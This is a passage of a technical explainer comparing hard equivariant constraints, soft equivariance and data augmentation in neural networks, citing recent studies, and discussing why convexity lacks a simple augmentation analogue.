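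In the other set, data were practically unlimited and computation varied by a factor of 1,000. The equivariant network had the lower test error at every level, by a similar factor each time. A correct restriction can remain useful even when data are plentiful. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and training time for the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten. Their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so its practical advantage may be smaller. They also note that prominent models of protein folding and molecular shapes use ordinary architectures with augmentation instead.

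Other work suggests that a soft preference for symmetry often suffices. Wilson describes networks that combine an equivariant part with an unrestricted part, with a soft preference for the equivariant one. They often matched fully equivariant networks when the symmetry was exact and did much better when it was only approximate. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) measures how far a layer departs from symmetry as the difference between transforming before and after the layer, divided by the sizes of the weights and the input. This allows a choice of intermediate levels between exact symmetry and none.

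But augmentation doesn't guarantee symmetry. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested networks on images in which individual objects changed size. Augmentation made their predictions more consistent, but not reliably so, even with a penalty for inconsistency.

Convexity has no equally simple form of augmentation. Rotating a labelled example gives another labelled example, but knowing a convex function's values at two points gives only an upper limit on its value between them. A soft preference for convexity therefore needs a penalty on violations, which requires a lot of computation when there are many inputs. The case for a hard constraint is weaker for image classification than for physics, because no known law makes the class scores convex functions of the pixels.
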